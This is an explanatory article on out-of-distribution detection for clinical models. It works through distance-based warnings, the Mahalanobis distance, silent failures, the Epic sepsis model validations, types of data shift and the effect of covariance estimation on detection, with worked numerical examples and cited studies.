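# Out-of-distribution detection for clinical models: distance from the training data as a warning of unreliable predictions

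## What distance from the training data is meant to tell a clinician

Out-of-distribution detection in medicine means measuring how far a patient's data are from the data used to train a predictive model, and warning the clinician when that distance is large. A clinical model is any program that uses patient data, such as blood results, a scan or entries in the hospital record, to make a prediction, such as a diagnosis or the risk of dying within a month. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients, which are the training data, and a hospital then runs it on new patients. The detector runs alongside the model and returns a separate number that measures how similar the new patient is to those past patients.

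*Assessing Model Applicability*, an online tutorial for clinical laboratories, gives an example of an out-of-distribution blood panel with sodium at 83, chloride at 60, potassium at 1.7, calcium at 5 and glucose at 1,500, in the usual American units. A normal sodium is near 140. Salts this dilute with glucose this high look more like a sample drawn from an arm with a glucose drip running than like a disease.

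The model is a logistic regression, the simple formula behind many hospital risk scores, and it estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It multiplies each blood value by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total z, and converts the total into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This calculation works for any numbers and includes no check of whether a sodium of 83 falls inside the range of the data used to set the weights. The clinician therefore sees a risk of 4% or 97% displayed just as it would be for any other patient. As the blood values become more extreme, z also usually grows in size, which pushes p towards 0 or 1 when the prediction should be less certain.

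### Near and far

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike a model's training data. Whether an input counts as OOD always depends on a stated reference set, the collection of cases from which a detector measures distance. For example, a scan of a child's chest would be OOD if the reference set contained only adult scans, but not if it contained similar paediatric scans. Near-OOD inputs differ subtly from the reference set, such as scans from another scanner or hospital, while far-OOD inputs differ grossly, such as scans of another organ. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, trained a program to outline Covid-19 lesions on chest CT, then tested it on near-OOD chest scans from two other public collections and far-OOD CT scans of the spleen and colon.

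Papers differ on what counts as near or far out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, starts from a classifier that separates Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing on brain MRI. It treats scans from a scanner absent from training as in-distribution but "covariate-shifted", scans of brains with stroke lesions as near OOD, and scans of hearts and abdomens as far OOD. It also classes CT scans of the same people as near OOD, because brain shrinkage shows less clearly on CT. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), near OOD means classes held back from training within one dataset, and far OOD means other datasets. A hospital can learn little from a good result on "near OOD" without knowing which definition the testers used.

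### A silent failure, and how to measure it

A silent failure is a wrong or degraded prediction given without warning. González and colleagues trained their lung lesion program on 160 scans from several centres and countries, but its outlines still deteriorated on scans from elsewhere. A novice radiologist cannot easily tell a bad outline from a good one because lung lesions do not form large connected areas.

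The best-known case in hospital records is a sepsis model from the software company Epic Systems, which ran at hundreds of US hospitals and gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The results also help explain the measures this field relies on.

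The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

With the alert threshold set at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that set off an alert, was therefore 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who set off no alert, works out at 83%. Because sepsis is uncommon, the other 17% produced about 6,100 false alarms, compared with 843 true ones.

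Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about twenty of every hundred patients with a predicted risk of 20% should develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that calibration was poor as well. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, since halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians, gives the example of a model built on patients at specialist referral hospitals. The risks it predicts may be inaccurate in primary care.

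Nothing on the screen distinguished the missed patients from the rest, and there is no reason to assume that a distance score would have caught them. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, attributed the gap between the model's claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had taken its cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. If he is right, the problem was what the model had learned to predict, and the patients at Michigan need not have looked unusual.

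The Michigan result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the same model, with very large differences between sites. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for that version at four US health systems. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still running the original in August 2025.

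### What can change between training and use

Statisticians sort such mismatches by what changes. Write x for the patient's data and y for the outcome.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and outcome, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a hospital's new MRI scanner might produce grainier images, but a shrunken hippocampus still has the same diagnostic meaning.

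Prevalence shift is a change in how common the outcome is, P(y), without a change in the features of patients who have it or of patients who don't, P(x|y). Sepsis incidence across the four health systems in the 2026 Epic study ranged from 2.2% in Cleveland to 7.1% in Oregon. If the two sites differed only in prevalence, a model that was well calibrated in Oregon would overestimate risk in Cleveland. For a patient given a 20% risk, or odds of 1 to 4, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds by (0.022/0.978) ÷ (0.071/0.929), or about 0.29, so the correct risk for an identical patient in Cleveland would be 7%. The AUROC would be the same at both sites, and no individual patient would look unusual.

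In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input implies a different outcome. If a new drug halves deaths from an infection, admission results that used to indicate a 30% risk of dying now indicate 15%. Changing the definition of the outcome can also cause concept shift. The same record can count as sepsis under a clinical definition and as something else under a billing code, so concept shift is the closest fit to Singh's account of the Epic model.

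A distance score uses x alone. It has its best chance with covariate shift, and it can miss the other two entirely.

Real episodes seldom have one clear cause. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives the changed mix of patients as a possible cause, but cautions that even accurate alerts disrupt a ward that is short of staff. The change can also be slow, and its effect too small for staff to notice from one patient to the next. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on data from 2008–2010 to intensive-care patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, about 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised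 seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the training period.

### The model's own confidence

Most classifiers already return a probability for their chosen answer, which can look like a warning signal. A neural network gives each possible answer k a raw score z_k, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j). The probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed answers, so a network that sorts chest films into "pneumonia" and "normal" assigns no probability to "neither", whatever the film shows.

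Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the highest softmax probability as a detector. (The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection".) When they fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, even though the noise contained no digits. Genuine digits mostly scored higher still, so confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. Confidence did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs were more like the training data. For a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 against tweets and only 0.61 against blog posts.

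Later work explained why it is misleading to take a model's confidence at face value. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always become highly confident far from their training data. This happens for the same reason as in the example of the logistic regression and the sodium of 83. Far enough from the data, the network behaves like a single linear formula, so the gaps between its raw scores keep widening, and the softmax turns wide gaps into near-certainty.

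*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection to using confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs. Confidence measures uncertainty about which of the model's classes is correct, not about whether the input belongs to any of them. It is therefore low for familiar but ambiguous images and high for unfamiliar images that happen to share the distinguishing features of one class. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, over 60% of unfamiliar ones.

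Still, softmax confidence has proved hard to beat. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), softmax scores were best or nearly best at detecting errors under many kinds of shift, with new classes the only exception. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023), no published alternative beat the softmax baseline across realistic sources of failure in biomedical images. But substantial rates of silent failure remained in three of the four tasks, so the baseline is still not good enough for a hospital.

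### From "far" to "probably wrong"

A distance score compares the input directly with the reference set instead of using the output probabilities. Every such detector rests on the inference that the model is more likely to be wrong about an input far from that set. González and colleagues argue in almost those words that a large distance means the input produces patterns inside the network that the training scans never produced, so nobody should trust the resulting output.

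Laboratory medicine uses a simpler version of this idea called the applicability domain, the range of inputs for which a model can give a reliable prediction. The simplest version sets an upper and a lower limit for each test. A sodium of 83, for example, would fall outside any sensible limits. But separate limits miss unusual combinations of values. Urea and creatinine normally rise together when kidneys fail, so a very high creatinine with a low urea is unusual even if each value is common on its own. Measures that consider all the tests together are therefore preferred, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the tests vary and correlate.

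Epic's second sepsis model comes with a crude rule of this kind. On the company's advice, hospitals ignore first-hour scores for patients whose blood count has not come back, because those scores vary too much. As a result, some patients develop sepsis before the model can give a usable score. At the four sites Wong and colleagues studied, this excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases from the evaluation.

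A large distance is meant to show that an input is unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity is meant to warn that the prediction is unreliable. Either step can fail. The distance depends on which numbers describe the input, and those numbers may omit the features that make it unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not rewarded features that distinguish dogs from cats. The second step can fail because unfamiliarity makes an error more likely, not certain. Engineers try to build models that work with other hospitals' scanners, and when they succeed, the model reads a distant scan correctly.

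A prediction can be flagged or not flagged, and right or wrong, which gives four possible combinations. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model makes predictions for 1,000 patients and gets 100 wrong, and a detector flags 50 of the patients as far from the reference set.

| | Prediction wrong | Prediction right |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20: the clinician has a chance to catch the error | 30: false alarm, at the cost of a needless check |
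| Not flagged | 80: silent failure | 870: ordinary use |

The prediction is wrong for 40% of the flagged patients and about 8% of the others, so the second step holds, and predictions for patients far from the training data are riskier. But the detector flagged only 20 of the 100 wrong predictions. The other 80 went to clinicians without a flag, and those clinicians might well have taken its absence as reassurance.

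Many tests of OOD detectors measure how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, whereas failure detection means ranking or flagging predictions by whether they are wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated these as two separate problems from the start. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets and concluded that better OOD detection does not necessarily bring better detection of errors on familiar kinds of data. A detector that flags every scan from a new machine, and no others, has a perfect AUROC for OOD detection. But if the model reads those scans as well as it reads the old ones, the flags only give the radiologist extra work.

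## Choosing the reference data and the features to measure

Anyone who builds a distance-based detector must first choose which past cases to measure from and which features will represent each case. Either choice can change whether the detector flags a given patient as unfamiliar.

### What to measure distance from

Many recent clinical models are trained in two stages. Developers first pretrain a neural network on a large, general collection of data, whose range is the model's pretraining distribution. They then adapt the network to one clinical task using a smaller set of cases with known outcomes. A foundation model is a network pretrained broadly enough to serve many tasks. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) pretrained a foundation model on the records of up to 1.8 million patients from Stanford's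 adult and children's hospitals. They then adapted it to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, using only adult inpatients. A ten-year-old could therefore resemble thousands of patients in the pretraining data but none in the adaptation data.

A hospital can also measure a new patient's distance from cases at a site where the model's predictions have proved accurate when compared with patient outcomes. Those cases need not come from the training data.

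Suppose a model that predicts death in hospital is applied to an 18-year-old admitted after a motorcycle crash. To keep the arithmetic simple, distance here is based on age alone and measured in standard deviations from the reference set's mean.

| Reference set | Mean age (standard deviation) | Distance of the 18-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data: a million patients of all ages | 40 (24) | 0.9 |
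| Adaptation data: 20,000 intensive-care patients | 66 (12) | 4.0 |
| Site with checked predictions: 3,000 patients at a trauma hospital | 36 (15) | 1.2 |

With a cut-off of 3, only the distance from the adaptation data triggers a flag. The short distance from the pretraining data suggests that the network has processed many young people's records, so its internal description of his is probably meaningful. But the developers fitted the step that turns this description into a risk of death on patients who were, on average, 48 years older, so his predicted risk is an extrapolation. The model's good results at the trauma hospital are somewhat reassuring, because the patients there include people like him. They would be more reassuring if the auditors had looked at the young patients separately, since a good average can hide poor predictions for one age group.

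To catch wrong predictions, it is natural to start by measuring distance from the adaptation data, because the model learned from them which inputs go with which outcomes. Distance from the pretraining data mainly helps detect inputs so unusual that the network's representation of them is meaningless. Computing both distances takes little computation, and it is informative when only one of them flags an input.

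A routine discharge note can be close to hospital data but far from the text used to pretrain a language model. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched for clinical abbreviations in the public text collections used to pretrain several language models. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in the discharge notes of MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. They estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a pretraining collection of 2.3 trillion word fragments, use it in that sense. Every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the question about AVSS. Further training on hospital notes can narrow such gaps. MeLLaMA, which had this training, answered 84% of the jargon questions correctly, compared with 61% for the general model it was built on. However, both the questions and some of MeLLaMA's extra training text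 came from MIMIC-IV notes.

Adding more data to the pretraining set makes more patients count as close to the training data, but it doesn't necessarily improve their predictions. *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (2025) reports that combining several pretraining cohorts of electrocardiograms made models perform markedly worse on outside data.

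### When the developer keeps the data

A hospital often can't obtain the pretraining data and may not know what they were. OpenAI has not disclosed the pretraining data of GPT-5 or gpt-oss-120b. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), which tests a model on notes from MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston database, warns that either may have been trained on those records. Nobody outside the company can tell whether such notes are near to or far from these models' training data.

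Dates can partly establish which data a model has not seen. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of language models in healthcare, inserted the names of drugs approved in 2025 into medical passages, because the models under test had finished training before then. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) applied similar reasoning to images. It compared 18 public models on 14 data sources and checked the model cards, which are information sheets published by the developers. The cards of three models name the chest X-ray collection MIMIC-CXR as pretraining data, and two of those also name three other collections. No card mentions any of the remaining sources. The study treated two X-ray collections as unseen, but only one of them was released after all the models. Even then, a later release date shows only that a model never trained on those particular files, and the images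 in them may still look just like older ones.

Some researchers guess how close a dataset is to a model's training data from how well the model performs on it. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), the public image model RAD-DINO did unexpectedly well on VinDr, a set of Vietnamese chest X-rays, and the paper suggests that RAD-DINO's pretraining data were probably closer to VinDr. RAD-DINO's model card doesn't list VinDr. The explanation may be right, but a detector uses closeness to predict accuracy, so it has to measure closeness without knowing the accuracy.

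Even a published model may come with too little documentation. *FoMoH* (2025) tested health-record models at hospitals other than the ones that trained them, but had to leave out MOTOR, whose weights are public, because there was too little information on the units of the laboratory tests in its pretraining data. A normal glucose is about 5.5 millimoles per litre, or 99 milligrams per decilitre. If the hospital guesses the wrong unit, a healthy patient looks critically ill and very far from the reference set.

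A cooperative developer can release summary statistics instead of patient records. For each class of diagnosis, the developer runs the training cases through the network and stores the mean of every feature and the covariances between features, which are enough to compute the Mahalanobis distance. With 512 features, that comes to 131,840 numbers per class, or about half a megabyte. These statistics lose detail about how the training cases are distributed. If the training data contained newborns and adults but no children, the mean would fall somewhere between the two groups, and a child could look more typical than anyone in the training data. Methods that compare a new case with its nearest neighbours avoid this problem, but the hospital then needs the embedding of every training case, which is the list of numbers the network uses to represent that case internally. Developers may be unable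 to share these embeddings for legal or commercial reasons.

*DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare a new scan with the training images while the scan stays at the hospital and the images stay with the developer. It measures how hard the scan is to tell apart from the training images. For each scan, the hospital and developer jointly train a small classifier to label that scan 1 and every training image 0, starting from the clinical model's inner layers. In each round, the hospital trains one copy on its scan and the developer trains another on the training images. The hospital sends its copy's parameters to the developer, who averages the two copies, with a weight of 0.2 for the hospital's and 0.8 for the developer's, and sends the result back. Training stops when the classifier has identified the scan in several consecutive checks and labels at least 85% of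 the training images correctly. Less familiar scans take fewer rounds to separate, so the number of rounds serves as the score. Random cropping and flipping keep the classifier from memorising the scan.

The best version of DIsoN compares an image only with training images of the class that the clinical model has predicted for it. Wagner and colleagues tested this version on chest X-rays with pacemakers, skin photographs with rulers and breast ultrasounds with text on them, after training on images without these features. Its average AUROC was 0.795, compared with 0.630 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.740 for the best alternative, which requires training the clinical model in a special way. However, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, DIsoN also accepted 56% of unfamiliar ones. On microscope images of tumours, its AUROC was 0.983 when the unfamiliar images came from an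 entirely different application, but 0.690 when the differences were in equipment, staining or cancer type.

Processing each scan takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes, which is acceptable for a routine film but inconvenient in an emergency department. The developer must also keep the training data and a server available for as long as hospitals use the product. No image leaves the hospital, but parameters trained on a single scan can contain information about it, so a hospital's privacy officer would still have concerns.

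If the developer offers nothing, the hospital can use a separate public encoder, a network that turns an image into an embedding, without anyone's permission. It runs the encoder on a reference set it chooses, such as past scans for which staff have confirmed that the clinical model was right, and then on each new scan. The drawback is that the distances come from a different network than the one making the predictions. The clinical model may ignore the feature that makes a scan unusual, or may depend on one that the encoder discards. A medical encoder isn't necessarily better than a general one. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) found that pretraining on a type of medical image unlike the one in the task could give worse accuracy than pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It didn't test distance scores, but the finding is a reason to try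 a general encoder as well.

### Raw measurements

The simplest features are the raw data, such as laboratory values or a list of diagnosis codes. Their great advantage is that staff can see why the system flagged a patient. For images, raw pixel values are nearly useless because moving the patient by a centimetre changes almost every pixel.

In health records, raw features also change when the way data are recorded changes. In October 2015, US hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which gave diagnoses new codes. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tracked a model that predicted heart failure and stroke, trained on patients up to the end of 2013. Its AUROC declined gradually, then fell fast between October and December 2015. A distance based on raw codes would rightly have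 jumped at the same time, but the remedy was to translate the codes with a table rather than to be more cautious about individual patients. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes the same problem when moving a model between health systems, where more than 20% of the medical codes did not match. After the researchers aligned the codes, the model did well with only a handful of local examples. Codes and units should therefore be aligned before anyone interprets a distance as information about the patient.

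### An inner layer of the clinical model

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each turning the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers. A detector can use any layer's output as its embedding. Researchers commonly chose the last hidden layer, just before the output layer, until *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) showed that this can be a poor choice.

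They trained ResNet18, a small standard image network, to recognise fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays that showed no pacemakers, tubes or other devices. They gave it X-rays with pacemakers and computed the Mahalanobis distance after each of the network's dozens of operations. In a separate experiment, they trained on men and tested on women. The AUROCs for telling the unfamiliar X-rays from the familiar ones were as follows:

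| Score | Unseen pacemakers | Unseen sex |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Distance at the last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Distances at several layers, added up | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| The same sum without the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Distance at the best single point | 0.751 (operation 51) | 0.722 (operation 44) |

Distance measured at the last hidden layer did no better than softmax confidence, which it was meant to improve on. As with the dogs in the test by Li and colleagues, training had probably not rewarded learning the features that would have helped, since pacemakers are a poor predictor of fluid around the lungs.

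The best layer for detection also differed between pacemakers and sex. Anthony and Kamnitsas confirmed that it depends on the abnormality by pasting grey squares or white rings onto X-rays. Detection of each mark peaked at a different depth, and the mixture of layers that worked best for one made detection of the other worse. They could find the best layer only because they had examples of the abnormality to test on, which a hospital trying to detect abnormalities it hasn't anticipated does not have.

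They therefore ran four detectors at different depths and flagged an X-ray if any one of them fired. On pacemakers and sex together, this gave a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best single mixture of layers. They present the figure as an upper bound because they had tuned the thresholds on those same two problems. Each extra detector can also add false alarms.

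Distances from several layers need rescaling before they are added together. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that the raw score grows with the number of features in a layer, so the deep layers dominate without a correction. The survey also reports that Mahalanobis distance tends to do well when the setting of an image has changed and badly when the image shows a disease absent from the training data.

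The choice of layer also affects how to read the DIsoN results. For pacemakers, Wagner and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.555 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.839 for DIsoN. The Mahalanobis figure is close to what Anthony and Kamnitsas got at the last hidden layer, and far below the 0.751 they got at their best point. The two clinical models had different tasks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but some of DIsoN's lead may come from a weak baseline.

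### Embeddings from a foundation model

A foundation model's embeddings are less tied to one task, so they may keep details that a fluid detector would throw away. How well distance works on them depends heavily on the network's training, as Müller and Hein (2024) found with everyday photographs in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*. They compared 296 vision transformers, a common type of image network, all adapted to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They measured the false positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts as familiar.

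Mahalanobis distance gave the best results on photographs of unfamiliar things, with rates below 30%, when the developers had pretrained the network on a larger version of ImageNet with 21,000 classes. The rates were commonly above 90% with CLIP, a pretraining method that matches images to their captions. Several medical image models, such as BiomedCLIP, learn from images and captions in a similar way. Müller and Hein did not test medical images, so their result is only a reason to check these models before relying on distances from them.

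The learning rate, which controls the size of the steps by which training adjusts a network, mattered almost as much. When models pretrained on the larger ImageNet were adapted with a learning rate of 0.01, most of the resulting detectors let through almost none of a set of artificial noise images. With a rate of 0.03, they always let through at least 30%, and often far more. Accuracy on ordinary photographs could be just as high at either rate, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

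Müller and Hein also tested the same networks before adaptation, using the adaptation data as the reference set, and detection was always worse before adaptation than after. For a hospital that uses its own adaptation data in the same way, this favours embeddings from the adapted network over those from the original foundation model, at least until someone repeats the comparison on clinical images.

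A language model produces one embedding for each word or word fragment in a text, so the designer of a detector must also choose how to combine them into a single score for the document. Averaging them, the usual method, can hide one strange word in a page of ordinary ones. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) replaced the average with a learned weighting of the words. This cut the share of unfamiliar texts accepted as familiar from 28% to 5% in a news summarisation test, but only from 77% to 70% in a translation test. They did not test clinical notes, for which distance in a general-purpose embedding space may miss distinctions that matter clinically (*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, 2025).

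### What is known for health records

Guo and colleagues come closest to showing that broad pretraining helps with unfamiliar patients. Their network turned each patient's history of diagnoses, tests, procedures and drugs into an embedding of 800 numbers. They left the network unchanged and fitted a logistic regression to the embeddings, using admissions from 2009 to 2012. They compared this model with a logistic regression based on counts of what was in the record, and tested both on patients admitted up to 2021.

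For long hospital stays, the AUROC fell by an average of 1.3% with the pretrained network and 4.5% with the counts. For transfers to intensive care, it had fallen by 3.3% and 8.0% by 2017–2021. For readmission within 30 days, it fell more with the pretrained network (7.3%) than with the counts (4.4%). Calibration results were mixed. Larger pretraining sets generally improved the ranking of patients, but they also included more recent years, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the gain.

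In this study, "out-of-distribution" means admitted in a later year. Guo and colleagues did not measure how far any individual patient was from the pretraining cohort, although each patient already had an embedding and the calculation would have taken little compute. So we don't know whether the patients farthest from the 2009–2012 records were the ones with the wrong predictions.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have transferred health-record models between hospitals and countries, but no published study seems to have measured patients' distances from such a model's pretraining cohort and compared them with the model's errors. In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) writes that the behaviour of these models on new patient groups is poorly characterised. He proposes that they return a group of similar past patients and their outcomes with each prediction,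 but presents the expected benefits as untested hypotheses.

Researchers will have to decide what "similar" means. Zheng points out that a single embedding combines age, laboratory results, drugs and notes into one measure of similarity, but the best comparison group for a 75-year-old on diuretics may depend on whether the question is kidney injury or heart failure. Distance can also reflect how much staff wrote down. *Clin-JEPA* (2026) builds embeddings from hourly summaries of a patient's record. The embedding at admission differed from all later ones because the admission summary contained 40 statements on average, compared with 21 at hour 71. A detector built on such embeddings could flag a patient for having had many blood tests.

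For clinical language, the work closest to measuring distance from the pretraining data is by Jia and colleagues, who estimated how many pretraining documents explained each abbreviation in an older test set. These counts correlated with how often the models interpreted the abbreviations correctly, with coefficients between 0.56 and 0.72. A term's frequency in MIMIC-IV notes correlated only weakly with its frequency in Dolma (0.15), so a term that is familiar to doctors may be unfamiliar to the model. Nobody has turned these counts for single terms into a score for a whole note or a patient. The counts also require open pretraining data, so they can't be made for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 96% of the newer jargon questions, more than any other model in the comparison.

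## Calculating the distance

Once a hospital has chosen a reference set and the features to measure, it needs a formula that turns a new patient's features into one distance score. Most detectors start from the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features vary and correlate.

### Two blood tests

The squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the patient's features, and μ is the list of those features' means in the reference set. Σ is the covariance matrix, a square table of each feature's variance and each pair's covariance. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to the kinds of difference that are common in the reference set and more weight to the rare ones.

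Take creatinine and urea, the two kidney tests from the earlier example, and suppose their correlation in the reference set is 0.8. Both are standardised, so a value of 1.5 means 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Writing a for creatinine and b for urea, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

If both of a patient's values are 1.5, D² is (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5. If creatinine is 1.5 but urea is −1.5, D² is (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5. When the reference data follow a normal distribution, 99% of reference patients have a D² below 9.21, and only about one in 77,000 would reach 22.5. Yet each of the second patient's results is unremarkable alone, since about 13% of reference patients are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean on any single test. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance is the same for both patients, because its square, a² + b², is 4.5 in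 each case.

Splitting the difference from the mean into uncorrelated directions gives the same values of D². In one direction the two tests rise together, and the variance is 1.8. In the other, one test rises as the other falls, and the variance is 0.2. The squared difference along each direction is divided by that direction's variance, and the results are added to get D². This gives 4.5 / 1.8 = 2.5 for the first patient and 4.5 / 0.2 = 22.5 for the second.

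If the clinical model sorts patients into classes, the detector uses a separate mean for each class and usually one covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean.

### Hundreds of features

An embedding usually has hundreds of features. The language model RoBERTa, for example, produces 768. Suppose these features are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. D² is then the sum of 768 squared values that average 1 each, so it averages 768 across reference patients, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39.

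If patients are shifted by three standard deviations in one feature, their expected D² rises by 3² = 9, to 777, which is a small change compared with its standard deviation of 39. The difference between two patients' scores has a standard deviation of about 56, so the AUROC for separating shifted from ordinary patients is Φ(9/56), or about 0.56, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A detector that used only the shifted feature would reach 0.97, because the other 767 features add only noise. If ten features shifted by the same amount, the AUROC would rise to about 0.94, so the distance works much better for patients who are unusual in many features.

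Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, simulated this dilution with 1,024 features. Their unfamiliar cases were eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean in one feature and ordinary in the rest, and the AUROC was only 0.83. They found a similar pattern in a real network trained to sort photographs into 100 classes. Photographs from ten other classes differed from familiar ones in the 120 directions with the most variance but looked similar in the remaining directions. Those remaining directions made up much of the total distance, and the AUROC was 0.75.

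### Too few patients to estimate the covariance

A covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries, and a small reference set can't determine them all. With 60 cases, the estimate includes variation in at most 59 directions, so the matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute, a pseudoinverse, gives no weight to the other 709 directions, so a patient could be extremely unusual in any of them without increasing the distance.

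Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much estimating the covariance matrix from few examples harms detection in requests to a chatbot. They adapted RoBERTa using five examples of each type of request, then tried to detect requests of other types. The AUROC was 0.85 when they estimated the covariance from 60 examples and 0.99 when they used about 30,000, with the network unchanged. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples.

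Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible by mixing the estimate with a much simpler matrix:

Σ_new = (1 − α) Σ + α v I

Here v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Directions that showed no variance in the sample now have a small variance, so differences along them count towards the distance. With α at 0.1, Talur and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. In a version with only three types of request, and so 15 examples, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.95. With 1,500 examples, shrinkage made no difference. A common method, Ledoit–Wolf, calculates α from the data by minimising the expected squared error of the matrix.

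Shrinkage discards some of the detector's information about correlations. In the kidney example, an α of 0.1 lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.72 and the second patient's D² from 22.5 to 16.1. With an α of 1, D² returns to 4.5 for both patients. *COMBOOD* (2026) notes that a related correction, which adds a constant to the diagonal, has the same limit because a large constant makes the result roughly proportional to Euclidean distance.

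Shrinkage does not fix dilution either. In the example with 768 independent features, Σ is already the identity matrix, so shrinkage leaves it unchanged and the AUROC stays at 0.56. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) also describes limits to what shrinkage can fix when the useful signal lies in high-variance directions, which the Mahalanobis distance weights least.

### Dropping features, or cancelling them out

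Another remedy is to calculate D² from only the directions in which the training data vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated directions and ranks them by variance, and the detector uses the top few. *ReMaD* (2026) argues for dropping the low-variance directions because dividing by a tiny variance magnifies noise. In the photograph test by Ren and colleagues, keeping the top 76 directions raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80. But they chose 76 by trying every possible value on the unfamiliar photographs, and a hospital would not have its unfamiliar cases in advance.

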